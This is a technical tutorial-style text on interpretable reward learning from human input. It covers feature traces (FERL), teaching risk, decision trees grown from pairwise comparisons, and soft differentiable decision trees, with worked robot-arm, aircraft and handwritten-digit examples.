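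A feature trace is a sequence of states along which the feature's value steadily declines. To teach tilt, the person starts with the cup upside down and turns it upright. To teach closeness to the laptop, they hold the gripper above the laptop and move it outwards until the distance seems safe. They don't have to assign a number to any state or perform the whole task. Traces work best when they start at different heights and move in different directions.

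Within a trace, each state should have a higher value than every later state. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 version of the work, yields 465 ordered pairs. The network $\phi$ maps each state to a number. The Bradley–Terry formula, with these numbers in place of returns and a temperature of 1, gives the probability $P(s \succ s')$ that $s$ has a higher value than $s'$.

Ordered pairs alone would allow one trace to decline from 5 to 4 and another from 2 to 1. FERL assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest, so it also pairs the starts with each other and the ends with each other. For these pairs the right prediction is 50%. The full training loss is

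$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered}} \log P(s \succ s') \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{equal}} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ now sets how much the equal pairs count. The second sum is smallest when the two states in each pair have the same value. Ten traces of 31 states give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 equal ones, so Bobu and colleagues repeated the equal pairs five times and set $\lambda$ to 10. A person who can't start at the top of the range or finish at the bottom can give a percentage instead. The method also rescales the finished feature so that its weight is comparable with the others.

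The robot then returns to the push that revealed the gap. It spreads the push smoothly over the rest of the planned trajectory $\xi$ to get a corrected trajectory $\xi_H$, and moves the weights towards the corrected totals:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi)\big)$$

Suppose the total tilt is 5 in the planned run and 1 in the corrected run, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. The new weight goes from 0 to 0.1 × (1 − 5) = −0.4. The robot updates only the feature that changed most, because people find it easier to correct one thing at a time. The update uses the maximum-entropy slope from the previous section, with one corrected run in place of the demonstrations and one planned run in place of the model's average.

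### How well taught features work

The researchers first taught an arm six features themselves and compared the results with the true formulas at 10,000 positions the arm could reach. Four traces were enough to teach distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The hardest feature penalised passing over either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. The network learned only the general shape of this feature from the positions of all the joints and objects (27 numbers), but it captured the detail when given just the nine relevant coordinates.

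They then compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which fits a neural reward directly to demonstrations. In one setting, the robot lacked a single feature, and the neural reward was also given the known features. In the other, the robot started with no features. FERL learned one, two or three features from up to ten traces each, then fitted the weights to one, two or three demonstrations. The neural reward was trained on up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. A demonstration had about twice as many states as a trace on average, so the neural reward had more data points.

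| Features to teach | Teacher | Result for FERL against the neural reward |
|---|---|---|
| One missing | Researchers, real arm | Closer to the true reward at every amount of data, and better trajectories |
| One missing | Novices, simulator | Closer to the true reward |
| All, from scratch | Researchers, real arm | Closer to the true reward overall; similar trajectories with one feature, better with two or three |
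| All, from scratch | Novices, simulator | No reliable difference |

With one missing feature, the neural reward's error did not fall steadily as the researchers added demonstrations, and it varied a lot with the demonstrations they picked. The from-scratch result for trajectories is weaker than it looks, because the difference became statistically significant only when the researchers dropped the one-feature task from the three and reran the analysis. The true features were also smooth functions of position or angle, which suits traces. Bobu and colleagues expect people to have trouble teaching features with sharp boundaries and abstract features such as comfort.

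The novices were 12 people aged 18 to 30, all with a technical background. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of moving a real one. After a practice round, each gave ten traces for each of three features. The features learned from their traces had errors much closer to those of features learned from the researchers' traces than to those of an untrained network. The difference between novices and researchers was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

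When a feature taught by a novice filled a gap in an otherwise correct list, the reward was still clearly better than the neural one. When novices taught all three features in the list, the errors combined and the reward was no longer better. The neural reward had the advantage of learning from the researchers' demonstrations on the real arm, but the researchers also helped FERL by supplying the corrections and demonstrations that set its weights and by telling the novices which features to teach. Nobody tested whether novices would recognise the missing feature themselves.

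### Choosing which feature to add

If several features are missing and each costs effort or a new sensor, the designer has to choose. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure what a gap could cost. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, scaled to a length of 1, and let $A$ be the matrix that turns the true features into the ones the learner observes. The teaching risk is

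$$\rho = \max_{Av = 0,\ \|v\| \le 1} w^* \cdot v$$

A vector $v$ with $Av = 0$ is a change in feature totals that the learner can't observe, and $\rho$ is the largest gain in true reward from such a change of length 1. If the learner observes some features and lacks the others entirely, $\rho$ is the length of the vector of true weights on the missing features. With true weights of −0.8 on closeness and −0.6 on tilt, $\rho$ is 0.6 for a robot that can't observe tilt and 0.8 for one that can't observe closeness. If the robot that can't observe tilt matches the expert's total closeness exactly but has a total tilt 10 higher, its true reward is 6 points lower than the expert's.

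The risk adds a term to Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. If the learner matches the teacher's observable totals to within $\epsilon$, the gap in true performance is less than

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \rho \cdot \text{diam}$$

where diam is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and $\sigma(A)$, which is 1 when the learner simply lacks some features, measures how far $A$ shrinks observable differences. Better imitation reduces only the first term.

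Perfect demonstrations don't make up for a missing feature either. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards rising from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and a learner that can observe only whether it is in the middle cell. An expert who goes to the right-hand end produces the same observable totals as a policy that goes to the left-hand end, so the learner may end up with the worst possible behaviour. A teacher who stays around the middle cell and the one to its right earns less reward, but the worst policy that matches this demonstration is much better than going to the left-hand end.

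The algorithm repeatedly teaches whichever available feature reduces the risk most. Over 100 random grids with 70 candidate features, it did better than teaching features in random order. Choosing the feature that most improved the learner's simulated performance did slightly better still, but took much longer to run. Learners often performed well even when the risk was high, so the guarantee is pessimistic. The algorithm also needs the true reward weights, which a person usually can't state. It can help an expert decide which known missing feature to teach first, but it can't discover unknown ones.

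### Building features without a teacher

Some methods build new features from existing measurements instead of asking a person. Bobu and colleagues describe two in their review of earlier work. Ratliff, Bradley and others (2007) train regression trees, which are decision trees with a number at each leaf, to tell an expert's trajectories from others. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) join simple measurements with "and", which could produce the "close and full" feature for the cup. Neither method could build tilt from a list of measurements that doesn't include the cup's orientation.

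Both constructions produce rules that a person can read, but the tree method performs much worse than later methods when the demonstrator isn't an expert. The method that uses "and" works for problems with discrete states and needs hand-built components, so it is poorly suited to a robot arm. FERL needs no list of components because its network starts from raw positions, although someone still has to decide which positions to include.

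Language models are a newer source of candidate features. Merker and colleagues (2026), citing earlier work, note that a designer can get features from one by giving it a short task description. Their own method assumes that the feature list already exists, so the language model's votes can remove a listed feature, such as the apple beside the laptop, but can't add a missing one, such as tilt.

A proposed feature comes with a name, but someone still has to turn "keep the cup upright" into a calculation on the robot's measurements and check it against people's answers. Runs D and E are a weak check, because adding speed as a feature would also lower the loss if the arm happened to move faster in E. A better check is to fit the weights with and without the proposed feature and compare the loss on answers not used in the fitting, including answers about pairs in which tilt and speed vary separately.

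### Is a taught feature still readable?

After FERL, the reward is still a weighted sum whose weights show how much each feature counts. But the taught feature is a neural network with about 6,000 parameters, whose value nobody can work out by hand. Its label, "distance from the laptop", describes what the teacher meant to teach, which may not be what the network computes. At the extreme, a teacher could train one feature called "good behaviour" and give it a weight of 1. That reward would technically be a weighted sum but otherwise a neural reward. Haug and colleagues rule out a similar shortcut in their theory by assuming that the teacher can teach only a fixed set of features, and suggest that for human learners these should be simple combinations of observable quantities.

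A network that computes a single feature is still easier to check than a whole neural reward. Bobu and colleagues drew each taught feature as a coloured map of its values across the positions the arm could reach, next to a map of the true feature. After seeing these maps, the novices generally believed that the robot had learned the right thing. The best teachers were more confident than the others even before they saw the maps. The researchers suggest that a person could look at the map and accept or reject the feature, or that the robot could check whether its confidence rises once it has the new feature. They tested neither idea.

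A map can also look correct when the network has learned the wrong feature. When the inputs included both positions and orientations, the networks learned accidental correlations, which most affected features such as distance from a laptop in a new place. If the laptop was always in one spot during training, a network could learn the spot instead of the laptop, and a map drawn with the laptop there would look correct. To catch this error, a checker has to move the laptop and redraw the map.

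If the map shows a clean disc around the laptop wherever the laptop stands, the designer may no longer need the network in the reward. The true feature in the experiments was 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance to the laptop, or zero if that was negative. A designer could write that formula into the reward and use the network only to find the radius the teacher had in mind.

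## Growing a decision tree from pairwise comparisons

The laptop feature's penalty is zero beyond 0.3 metres. In a weighted sum, somebody has to find each such threshold and write it into a feature, whereas the algorithm that fits a decision tree chooses which features to split on and at what values. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a way to grow such a tree from pairwise comparisons. Bewley and colleagues revised the algorithm later that year, and *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) presented the revised version for aerospace engineers.

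Each branching point of a reward tree asks whether one feature is above or below a threshold. If $n_l(\xi)$ is the number of steps that trajectory $\xi$ spends in leaf $l$, and $r_l$ is the leaf's reward, the return is

$$\hat G(\xi) = \sum_l r_l\, n_l(\xi)$$

This is still a weighted sum of feature totals, so the order of the steps doesn't matter. But the features are now "steps spent in leaf 1", "steps spent in leaf 2" and so on, and the algorithm builds them itself.

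### Why gradient descent doesn't work

Gradient descent changes each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. Moving a threshold from 20 cm to 20.1 cm usually leaves the loss unchanged, because no recorded step lies between the two values. When a step does lie there, it moves from one leaf to the other and the loss jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't indicate which way to move the threshold. The choice of feature is also discrete, so small adjustments can't change a split on distance into a split on tilt.

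Trying every possible tree isn't practical either. The aircraft experiments used 30 features and 200 flights of about 20 steps, which allows up to 120,000 first questions and about 14 billion sequences of two questions. The algorithm therefore splits the problem into four simpler stages. It estimates a return for each run, turns the returns into leaf rewards, adds questions, and removes the ones that aren't worth keeping.

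### From comparisons to leaf rewards

The first stage ignores the features and gives each run one number, its estimated return $g$. The revised algorithm chooses the numbers that minimise the cross-entropy loss under the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\min_g \sum_{(i,j)} -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,g_i - g_j}}$$

where each pair $(i,j)$ is an answer in which the person preferred run $j$ to run $i$. Suppose the person in the cup example has also compared A with C and preferred A, and the estimates come out as 10 for run A, 4 for run B and 0 for run C. The algorithm would then rescale them so that their standard deviation equals the average length of a run. That would multiply all three by about 2.4, which changes no preference, so the example leaves it out.

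The algorithm also shifts the estimates so that either the lowest is 0 and the rest are positive, or the highest is 0 and the rest are negative. The sign matters when a run can end early, because positive rewards encourage an agent to prolong the run and negative rewards encourage it to end the run. Bewley and colleagues used negative rewards for a landing task, where an early end usually means success, and positive rewards for two tasks of fixed length.

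The original version used Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a normal curve instead of a logistic one. It treated the strongest possible answer as a 90% preference, which corresponds to a gap of 1.28 between two runs, and used least squares to find the estimates whose gaps best matched the answers. Bewley and Lecue had first tried two standard algorithms for the Bradley–Terry model. Both put most runs close to 0 and a few several orders of magnitude higher, and a single wrong answer could reorder the whole ranking. This may be because those algorithms normally output the exponential of the return. The revised version uses Bradley–Terry but fits the return directly, and the switch from Thurstone's model made little difference to the results.

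The next stage spreads each run's estimate evenly over its steps. If run $i$ has $T_i$ steps, each is worth $g_i/T_i$, and a leaf's reward is the average worth of the steps in it:

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\; g_i/T_i}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

Here $n_{il}$ is the number of steps that run $i$ spends in leaf $l$. In the cup example, each step is worth 1 in run A, 0.4 in run B and 0 in run C. If the tree splits on whether the cup is within 20 cm of the laptop, the near leaf holds 4 steps from B and 10 from C, so its reward is 1.6/14 = 0.11. The far leaf holds 10 steps from A and 6 from B, so its reward is 12.4/16 = 0.78. The predicted returns are 7.75, 5.11 and 1.14, which are in the right order but closer together than the estimates of 10, 4 and 0.

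### Two rules for choosing the next question

The algorithm starts with a single leaf and repeatedly adds the question that most improves some measure. The original version measures how much the steps in a leaf differ in worth:

$$S_l = \sum_i n_{il}\,\big(g_i/T_i - r_l\big)^2$$

The original version of the algorithm adds the question that most reduces the total of $S_l$ over all leaves. This is the standard rule for regression trees, so fast existing software can apply it. The revised version instead adds the question that leaves the fewest wrong comparisons, where a comparison is wrong if the preferred run doesn't have the higher predicted return.

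The two rules can give different results. Suppose the arm also moved faster than 0.5 metres per second at every step of run A, but at no step of runs B and C.

| Question | Leaf rewards | Predicted returns of A, B, C | Total of $S_l$ | Wrong comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 4.67, 4.67, 4.67 | 5.07 | 3 |
| Within 20 cm of the laptop? | 0.11 near, 0.78 far | 7.75, 5.11, 1.14 | 1.81 | 0 |
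| Faster than 0.5 m/s? | 1.00 fast, 0.20 slow | 10, 2, 2 | 0.80 | 1 |

Reducing variance favours the question about speed, because the fast leaf then holds only steps from the best run. But that split gives B and C the same return, and the person said that B was better. Minimising the number of mistakes favours the question about the laptop instead.

Counting mistakes takes more computation, since each candidate question changes the returns of every run that visits the leaf. It also stops as soon as no single question lowers the count, so it can miss a pair of questions that help only when used together. Bewley and colleagues tried a third rule based on the cross-entropy loss, but it was much slower and overfitted more.

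They compared the first two rules on three simulated jet tasks, with 1,000 comparisons from an oracle and ten repeats per task. They scored each tree by its oracle regret ratio, which is 0 if an agent trained on the tree does as well as one trained on the true reward and 1 if it does no better than a random policy.

| Task | Median, counting mistakes | Median, reducing variance |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another jet in a straight line | 0.120 | 0.284 |
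| Chase a jet that turns at random | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Approach a runway | 0.050 | 0.062 |

Counting mistakes gave a lower median than the variance rule each time, although neural rewards did better than both. The gap between the two rules was small in the runway task, and their best results across ten repeats were practically the same (0.011 and 0.010). The variance rule also added leaves quickly when there were few comparisons, which suggests it was fitting chance patterns in the early data.

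### Pruning

Once the tree stops growing, or reaches 100 leaves, the algorithm removes questions one at a time until a single leaf remains. From the trees along the way, it keeps the one with the lowest value of

$$E + \alpha L$$

where $E$ is the loss on the comparisons, $L$ is the number of leaves and $\alpha$ is a penalty that the designer sets. The revised version measures $E$ by counting mistakes and sets $\alpha$ to 0.005. If $E$ is the share of comparisons that the tree gets wrong, as in the published learning curves, an extra leaf has to correct more than 5 comparisons in 1,000 to be worth keeping. With that setting, the trees for all three jet tasks ended up with the 20 or so leaves mentioned earlier.

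The original version removes the most recently added questions first, and $E$ is the squared error of the Thurstone model. Bewley and Lecue set $\alpha$ to 0.01 on every problem and noted that the final tree was sometimes quite sensitive to this value. Bewley and colleagues report that the revised algorithm needed little tuning.

### Growing the tree while the agent learns

A fixed set of runs may not show the behaviour that the agent will adopt once it trains on the tree. The algorithm can instead run alongside the agent:

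1. The agent completes one run using the current tree as its reward.
2. The judge compares the new run with a few earlier ones, chosen at random.
3. The algorithm estimates the returns of all the runs again.
4. It grows a new tree from a single leaf and prunes it.
5. The agent starts its next run with the new tree.

In the jet experiments, the budget of 1,000 comparisons over 200 runs works out at about five per run.

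The original version kept the existing tree at step 4 and continued splitting it. A question chosen from a few early comparisons could then stay at the top, with every later question subdividing one of its two branches. Bewley and colleagues found that this locked the tree into poor early solutions. Regrowing the tree each time avoids this, and the questions still stabilise over time because each new run makes up a smaller share of the data.

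The original version chose its pairs more deliberately, favouring those with a high combined upper estimate of return. Each run's upper estimate was its predicted return plus two standard deviations, calculated from the variation within each leaf. This directs the judge towards runs whose return the tree may be overestimating. The original version also collected comparisons in batches that grew during training. In one experiment, the first batch had 1 comparison and the twentieth had 59. A constant rate would have concentrated the comparisons on the earliest runs.

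The type of agent determines how long the judge has to wait. For the jets, Bewley and colleagues used an agent that learns to predict the aircraft's motion and plans ten steps ahead by scoring imagined flights with the current tree. A new tree doesn't change the physics, so they trained the prediction model only once, on 100,000 random steps. An agent that learned its policy without a prediction model needed about 50,000 runs of the aircraft-following task to match the planning agent's performance after 200. That took 9 hours instead of 25 to 60 minutes, and a human judge would have spent most of that time waiting.

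### Four problems and 600 comparisons

The jet experiments used only oracles. Bewley and Lecue also collected answers from people, on four smaller problems:

- In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and holds it there.
- In LunarLander, it sets a spacecraft down gently on a pad.
- In FoodLava, it steers a dot through a walled maze, out of a "lava" area and into a "food" area.
- In RoboCar, it drives a car around four obstacles to a goal that moves to a random place for each run.

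Each experiment used 600 or 620 comparisons, roughly an hour of one person's time. The experiments with fixed data used runs saved from a pilot agent trained on the problem's true reward. An oracle or a group of people compared those runs, the algorithm fitted a tree to the comparisons, and five new agents trained with the tree as their reward. The new agents were then scored on the true reward.

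| Problem | Oracle, saved runs | 62 people, saved runs | Oracle, during training | One person, during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Matched the pilot agent | Slightly below the oracle's result | Slightly above the result with saved runs | Not tried |
| LunarLander | Slightly below the pilot | Slightly below the oracle's result | Slightly below the result with saved runs | Crashed at first; nearly matched the pilot on a second attempt |
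| FoodLava | Slightly below the pilot | Stopped short of the food | Slightly above the result with saved runs | Sometimes stopped short at first; nearly matched the pilot on a second attempt |
| RoboCar | Matched the pilot | Often ignored the goal | Slightly below the result with saved runs | Not tried |

Using saved runs, Bewley and Lecue grew small trees, with 9 leaves for FoodLava from the oracle's answers and 7 for Pendulum from people's answers. Every tree fitted to human answers split only on the state, not on the agent's actions.

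The 62 participants came from computer science and engineering groups and from the researchers' own contacts. Each rated ten pairs per problem on a scale from 0 to 10, without seeing the true reward. The method worked on the two problems that participants found easier to judge. The algorithm could fit a tree only after the whole survey ended, so it couldn't choose informative pairs along the way, and Bewley and Lecue think this lowered the scores.

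In FoodLava, the tree fitted to the survey gave a high reward to the whole upper third of the maze, and the agents went there and stayed without entering the food area. Most of the pilot's runs that reached the upper third had continued to the food, so the steps leading to the food looked as valuable as the steps in it.

RoboCar had the same problem in a less obvious form. The top of its tree sensibly gave the highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one for being within 5.84. Further out, the tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of the starting position and, inside the corridor, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always starts facing right, so most of the pilot's successful runs were to goals on the right and stayed in the corridor. Successful runs also often turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while many failed runs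 drove straight at the goal and got stuck. Two late runs by an agent trained on this tree both ranked in the agent's top 10% by learned reward. In one, the car reached the goal, and in the other it drove straight ahead although the goal was behind it.

The experiment with one human judge, who was one of the two researchers, had a different problem. The tree stopped changing after 100 runs, when the agent's learned reward was high, but the agent's true performance gradually fell as training continued. In LunarLander, the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent came down fast and crashed. In FoodLava, the leaf with the highest reward extended beyond the food area. The researchers then spread the same 600 comparisons over 190 runs for LunarLander and 300 for FoodLava. The new LunarLander tree penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the top leaf in FoodLava no longer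 extended beyond the food. Both agents nearly matched the pilot, and their performance did not decline later.

This is weaker evidence for the longer schedule than it looks, because each schedule was tried only once and the judge had already seen how the first attempt failed. The second LunarLander tree was also used for only 10 runs after its final update, compared with 100 in the first attempt, so a decline had much less time to appear.

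In an oracle-driven FoodLava experiment, the original version of the algorithm corrected its tree through step-by-step changes. It merged four leaves into one at the fourth batch, and between the eighth and tenth batches it split a leaf, merged it again and split it at a different threshold. The final top leaf started at 7.95 horizontally and 8.06 vertically, close to the food area's boundary of 8 on both axes.

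### Equal credit for every step

Bewley and Lecue blame unbalanced data for the failures with saved runs, but the rule that gives every step of a run the same credit also contributes. Suppose the true reward is 0 for each step until the arm has delivered the cup and 1 for each step after that, and the first stage recovers the returns perfectly. In run F, the arm spends 4 steps on a detour around the laptop and 6 with the cup delivered, for a return of 6. In run H, it spends 2 steps on the detour and 8 with the cup delivered, for a return of 8. In run J, it is stuck behind the laptop for all ten steps, for a return of 0.

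Equal credit gives the detour a reward of 0.67 per step and the delivered cup 0.71. An agent that never leaves the detour would get 6.7 per run, almost as much as the 7.0 for run H. A least-squares fit of the leaf rewards would instead find 0 for the detour and 1 for delivery, the only rewards that reproduce the returns exactly.

Bewley and Lecue tried least squares but rejected it because it gave extreme rewards to leaves that only very good or very bad runs had visited, even if those runs spent just one step there. Suppose that in the original cup runs, the cup rises above shelf height for one step of run A, and the tree gives that step its own leaf. Least squares then gives that step a reward of 4, steps near the laptop 0 and all other steps 0.67. An agent trained on these rewards would hold the cup above shelf height for the whole run and collect 40. Equal credit gives the step above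 shelf height a reward of 1 and the other steps far from the laptop 0.76.

Least squares is also slow because the leaf rewards depend on each other, so the algorithm has to solve for all of them again for every candidate question. They also tried TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating video game players from team results, by treating leaves as players and runs as teams. It gave plausible rewards for a fixed tree, but testing each new question would have taken seconds. Equal credit is quick, and a reader can trace a leaf's reward to particular runs and step counts.

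Any method that adds up rewards over steps also assumes that people judge runs that way. Bewley and Lecue point out that people may give too much weight to a run's most intense moment and its end, or may judge what nearly happened. They showed the two videos side by side on a loop to reduce the effect of memory, and they acknowledge that they make this assumption mainly for mathematical convenience.

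Collecting comparisons during training can correct the mistakes that equal credit causes. If an agent spends a whole run on the detour and the person ranks that run equal to the stuck run, the run's ten steps enter the detour leaf with a worth of 0. The leaf's reward falls from 0.67 to 0.25, so delivering the cup is clearly better again. The correction has to come from a run in which the agent exploits the mistake, so it cannot happen if the tree stops changing before then.

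## Training a soft decision tree by gradient descent

Bewley and colleagues' algorithm can split only on measurements named in advance, which an image doesn't have. Kalra and Brown's reward models for Atari games take four screens at a time, or 28,224 pixel values, and nobody could judge a game by whether one pixel is brighter than some threshold. Their soft tree takes the whole image as input at every branching point, or node, and gradient descent fits all the nodes and leaves together.

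Kalra and Brown (2022) tested a first version of their method on two tasks in *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees*, and the full paper followed in 2023. They took the tree's design from Frosst and Hinton (2017), who used it to classify images in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*.

### A threshold with a slope

Node $i$ sends an input $x$ to the left with probability

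$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

and to the right otherwise. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, $w_i$ holds one weight per input, and $b_i$ sets the position of the threshold. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability changes around it.

Suppose a tree for the cup example has one node, whose only input is the distance $d$ to the laptop in centimetres. With a weight of 1, $b = -20$ and $\beta = 1$, the probability of going left is $\sigma(d - 20)$. The left leaf ("far") has a reward of 1 and the right leaf ("near") has 0. The soft reward is the average of the leaves, weighted by their probabilities, and the hard reward is the value of the more probable leaf.

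| Distance | Soft reward | Hard reward | Fall in soft reward per cm if the threshold moves outwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 18 cm | 0.12 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 22 cm | 0.88 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 30 cm | 0.99995 | 1 | 0.00005 |

The last column shows why gradient descent works on the soft tree. Moving the threshold from 20 to 20.1 cm lowers the soft reward at 22 cm from 0.881 to 0.870, while the hard reward stays at 1. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) derives the slope of the soft reward with respect to the threshold for a tree with one node. Apart from a factor for the steepness, the slope is the difference between the two leaf values times $p(1-p)$, so it is largest at the threshold and almost zero far from it.

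The same slope helps the agent learn. If the arm moves the cup from 18 to 19 cm, the soft reward rises from 0.12 to 0.27, so the learning algorithm can reinforce that movement. The hard reward stays at 0 until the cup crosses 20 cm, so an agent that never crosses the threshold learns nothing from it. The slope helps only within a few centimetres of the threshold, though, and at 10 cm the soft reward is nearly as flat as the hard one. A smaller $\beta$ would widen the slope, but the reward would then separate the two sides of the threshold less clearly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards at 18 and 22 cm are 0.45 and 0.55.

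For complex images, Kalra and Brown use a convolutional node:

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\text{LeakyReLU}(\text{Conv}(x)) \cdot w_i + b_i\big)$$

The convolution slides a small filter across the image and computes how strongly each patch matches it. The leaky ReLU leaves positive responses unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The weights then apply to patterns such as edges instead of single pixels.

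### From nodes to a reward

The probability of reaching leaf $\ell$ is the product of the probabilities along the path to it:

$$P^\ell(x) = \prod_{i \in \text{left}(\ell)} p_i(x) \prod_{i \in \text{right}(\ell)} \big(1 - p_i(x)\big)$$

where left($\ell$) and right($\ell$) are the nodes at which that path turns left and right. A tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ leaves and $2^d - 1$ nodes, and the designer fixes the depth before training. The soft reward is

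$$r(x) = \sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\,\big(Q^\ell \cdot R\big)$$

$R$ is a list of reward values that the designer supplies, and $Q^\ell$ is a set of probabilities over that list, which the leaf acquires in training. Kalra and Brown tried two kinds of leaf:

- A fixed-value leaf chooses among several listed rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3.
- An interpolated leaf has only a minimum and a maximum, and its reward is a point between them.

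Fixed-value and interpolated leaves differ most in their hard output. If a fixed-value leaf assigns probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% to the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, its average is 2 but its hard output is 3, the most probable value. If an interpolated leaf puts two thirds of its weight on the maximum of 3 and the rest on the minimum of 0, both its average and its hard output are 2.

Training uses the cross-entropy loss on comparisons, with the soft reward summed over each trajectory. This avoids the error that equal credit caused in the previous section's algorithm, which gave a detour almost as much reward per step as a delivered cup. The loss on the three comparisons between runs F, H and J is about 0.65 with the equal-credit rewards and 0 for being stuck, but falls to about 0.13 with 0 for the detour and 1 for delivery. If the nodes already separate the three situations and the leaves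 range from 0 to 1, gradient descent will therefore move the detour's reward down to 0.

The range also keeps the rewards bounded, whereas the weights of a linear reward can grow without limit. Kalra and Brown treat its size as a matter of convenience, since rescaling doesn't change the best policy, but the size does affect the fit. With a range of 0 to 0.1 and runs of ten steps, two returns can differ by at most 1, so the model can never give an answer a probability above 73%. Shifting the range is harmless only if every run has the same length. Otherwise it changes how the returns of long and short runs compare, which is why Bewley and colleagues chose the sign of their rewards by task.

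### Handwritten digits as rewards

Kalra and Brown compared the leaves in grids where each cell contains a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. The digit's value is the true reward for being in that cell. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it moves in the chosen direction 80% of the time. The reward model receives only the images and comparisons between short trajectories, which a program labeled using the true values.

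They used 5 by 5 grids for the digits 0 and 1 and for 0 to 3, and 10 by 10 grids for 0 to 9. The trees had depths of 1, 2 and 4. For each learned reward, they optimised a policy and measured its true return as a percentage of the best possible return. The results for the two larger sets of digits are averages over 100 grids.

| Digits | Fixed values, soft | Fixed values, hard | Interpolated, soft | Interpolated, hard | Neural network | Random policy |
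|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 92.4% | 82.3% | 99.98% | 100% | 98.2% | 7.4% |
| 0–3 | 71.7% | 71.7% | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 7.6% |
| 0–9 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% | 7.9% |

Interpolated leaves did better in every setting. Expressive power can't explain this for soft output, because averaging fixed-value leaves can also produce any number between the lowest and highest rewards. The difference arose in training. In the tree with fixed-value leaves for the digits 0 to 3, all three internal nodes learned to respond to almost the same visual feature. Under hard output, the first two leaves always gave 0 and the other two always gave 3, so the digits 1 and 2 had no leaf of their own. The nodes also gave one branch a high probability for nearly every image, so the soft and hard results are the same.

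With interpolated leaves, the tree nearly matched the neural network. However, the designer had supplied the correct range of rewards, which a designer wouldn't know in a real task. The comparisons also contained none of the mistakes people make.

### What the hard output gives up

A soft reward from the depth-4 tree depends on all 15 nodes and 16 leaves, while a hard reward comes from one leaf with four nodes above it. For this reason, Frosst and Hinton chose the hard output for their classifiers, although averaging the leaves was slightly more accurate.

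Even the hard output, which is the reward at the most probable leaf, is chosen differently than in an ordinary decision tree. Suppose the root sends an image left with a probability of 55%, and the left node splits evenly, so each of its leaves has a probability of 27.5%. The right node sends 90% of the remaining 45% to one leaf, which supplies the reward because its probability of 40.5% is the highest. Following the likelier branch at the root would lead to one of the left leaves instead.

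In the digit grids, borderline images are a more likely explanation for the lower scores with hard output than sparse reward, since every cell has its own reward. If the tree gives a "3" a 55% chance of reaching a leaf worth 0 and a 45% chance of reaching a leaf worth 3, the soft reward is 1.35 and the hard reward is 0. On held-out comparisons between ten-digit trajectories, switching from soft to hard output cut the interpolated tree's accuracy from 90.8% to 81.8%. On Atari, where soft output also led to better scores, Kalra and Brown suspect that the hard reward was too sparse to learn from.

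Researchers who use soft trees as policies often simplify them further. Silva and colleagues keep only the feature with the largest weight at each node and rescale the threshold to match. For example, a node might send the cup left if its distance from the laptop plus half its height above the table exceeds 30 cm. A cup at a distance of 25 cm and a height of 20 cm gives a total of 35 cm, so it goes left. The simplified node checks only whether the distance exceeds 30 cm, so it sends the same cup right. In their user study, people worked more efficiently with the simplified trees than with a neural network, but the simplification can reduce performance. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024), soft trees reached the maximum score of 500 on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, but dropped to 128 after this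 kind of conversion.

Marton and colleagues avoid the conversion by training a hard tree from the start. Their method rounds each node's output to 0 or 1 when it computes an action, but ignores the rounding when it computes the slope. In the cup example, the output at 22 cm would be 1 while the slope for the threshold would still be 0.10. The resulting policies also scored 500 on CartPole, and their pruned trees averaged about 50 nodes and leaves. If a reward tree were trained this way, the fitted model and the readable one would be the same, but the agent would still receive a reward that jumps at each threshold. Each node also splits on a single input, so the method would need named features again.

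### Leaves that no state reaches

In Kalra and Brown's first tree for the Atari game Breakout, both nodes below the root sent every state left, so two of the four leaves were unreachable. One leaf of their tree for another game, Beam Rider, was also unreachable. Frosst and Hinton had seen the same problem in their classifiers. Once a node sends nearly everything one way, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for every input, so gradient descent can barely move the threshold back.

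Their remedy is a penalty on unbalanced nodes. Let $\alpha_i$ be the average probability of going left at node $i$, where each input counts in proportion to its probability of reaching that node. The penalty is

$$C = -\lambda \sum_i \big[\,0.5\log \alpha_i + 0.5\log(1-\alpha_i)\,\big]$$

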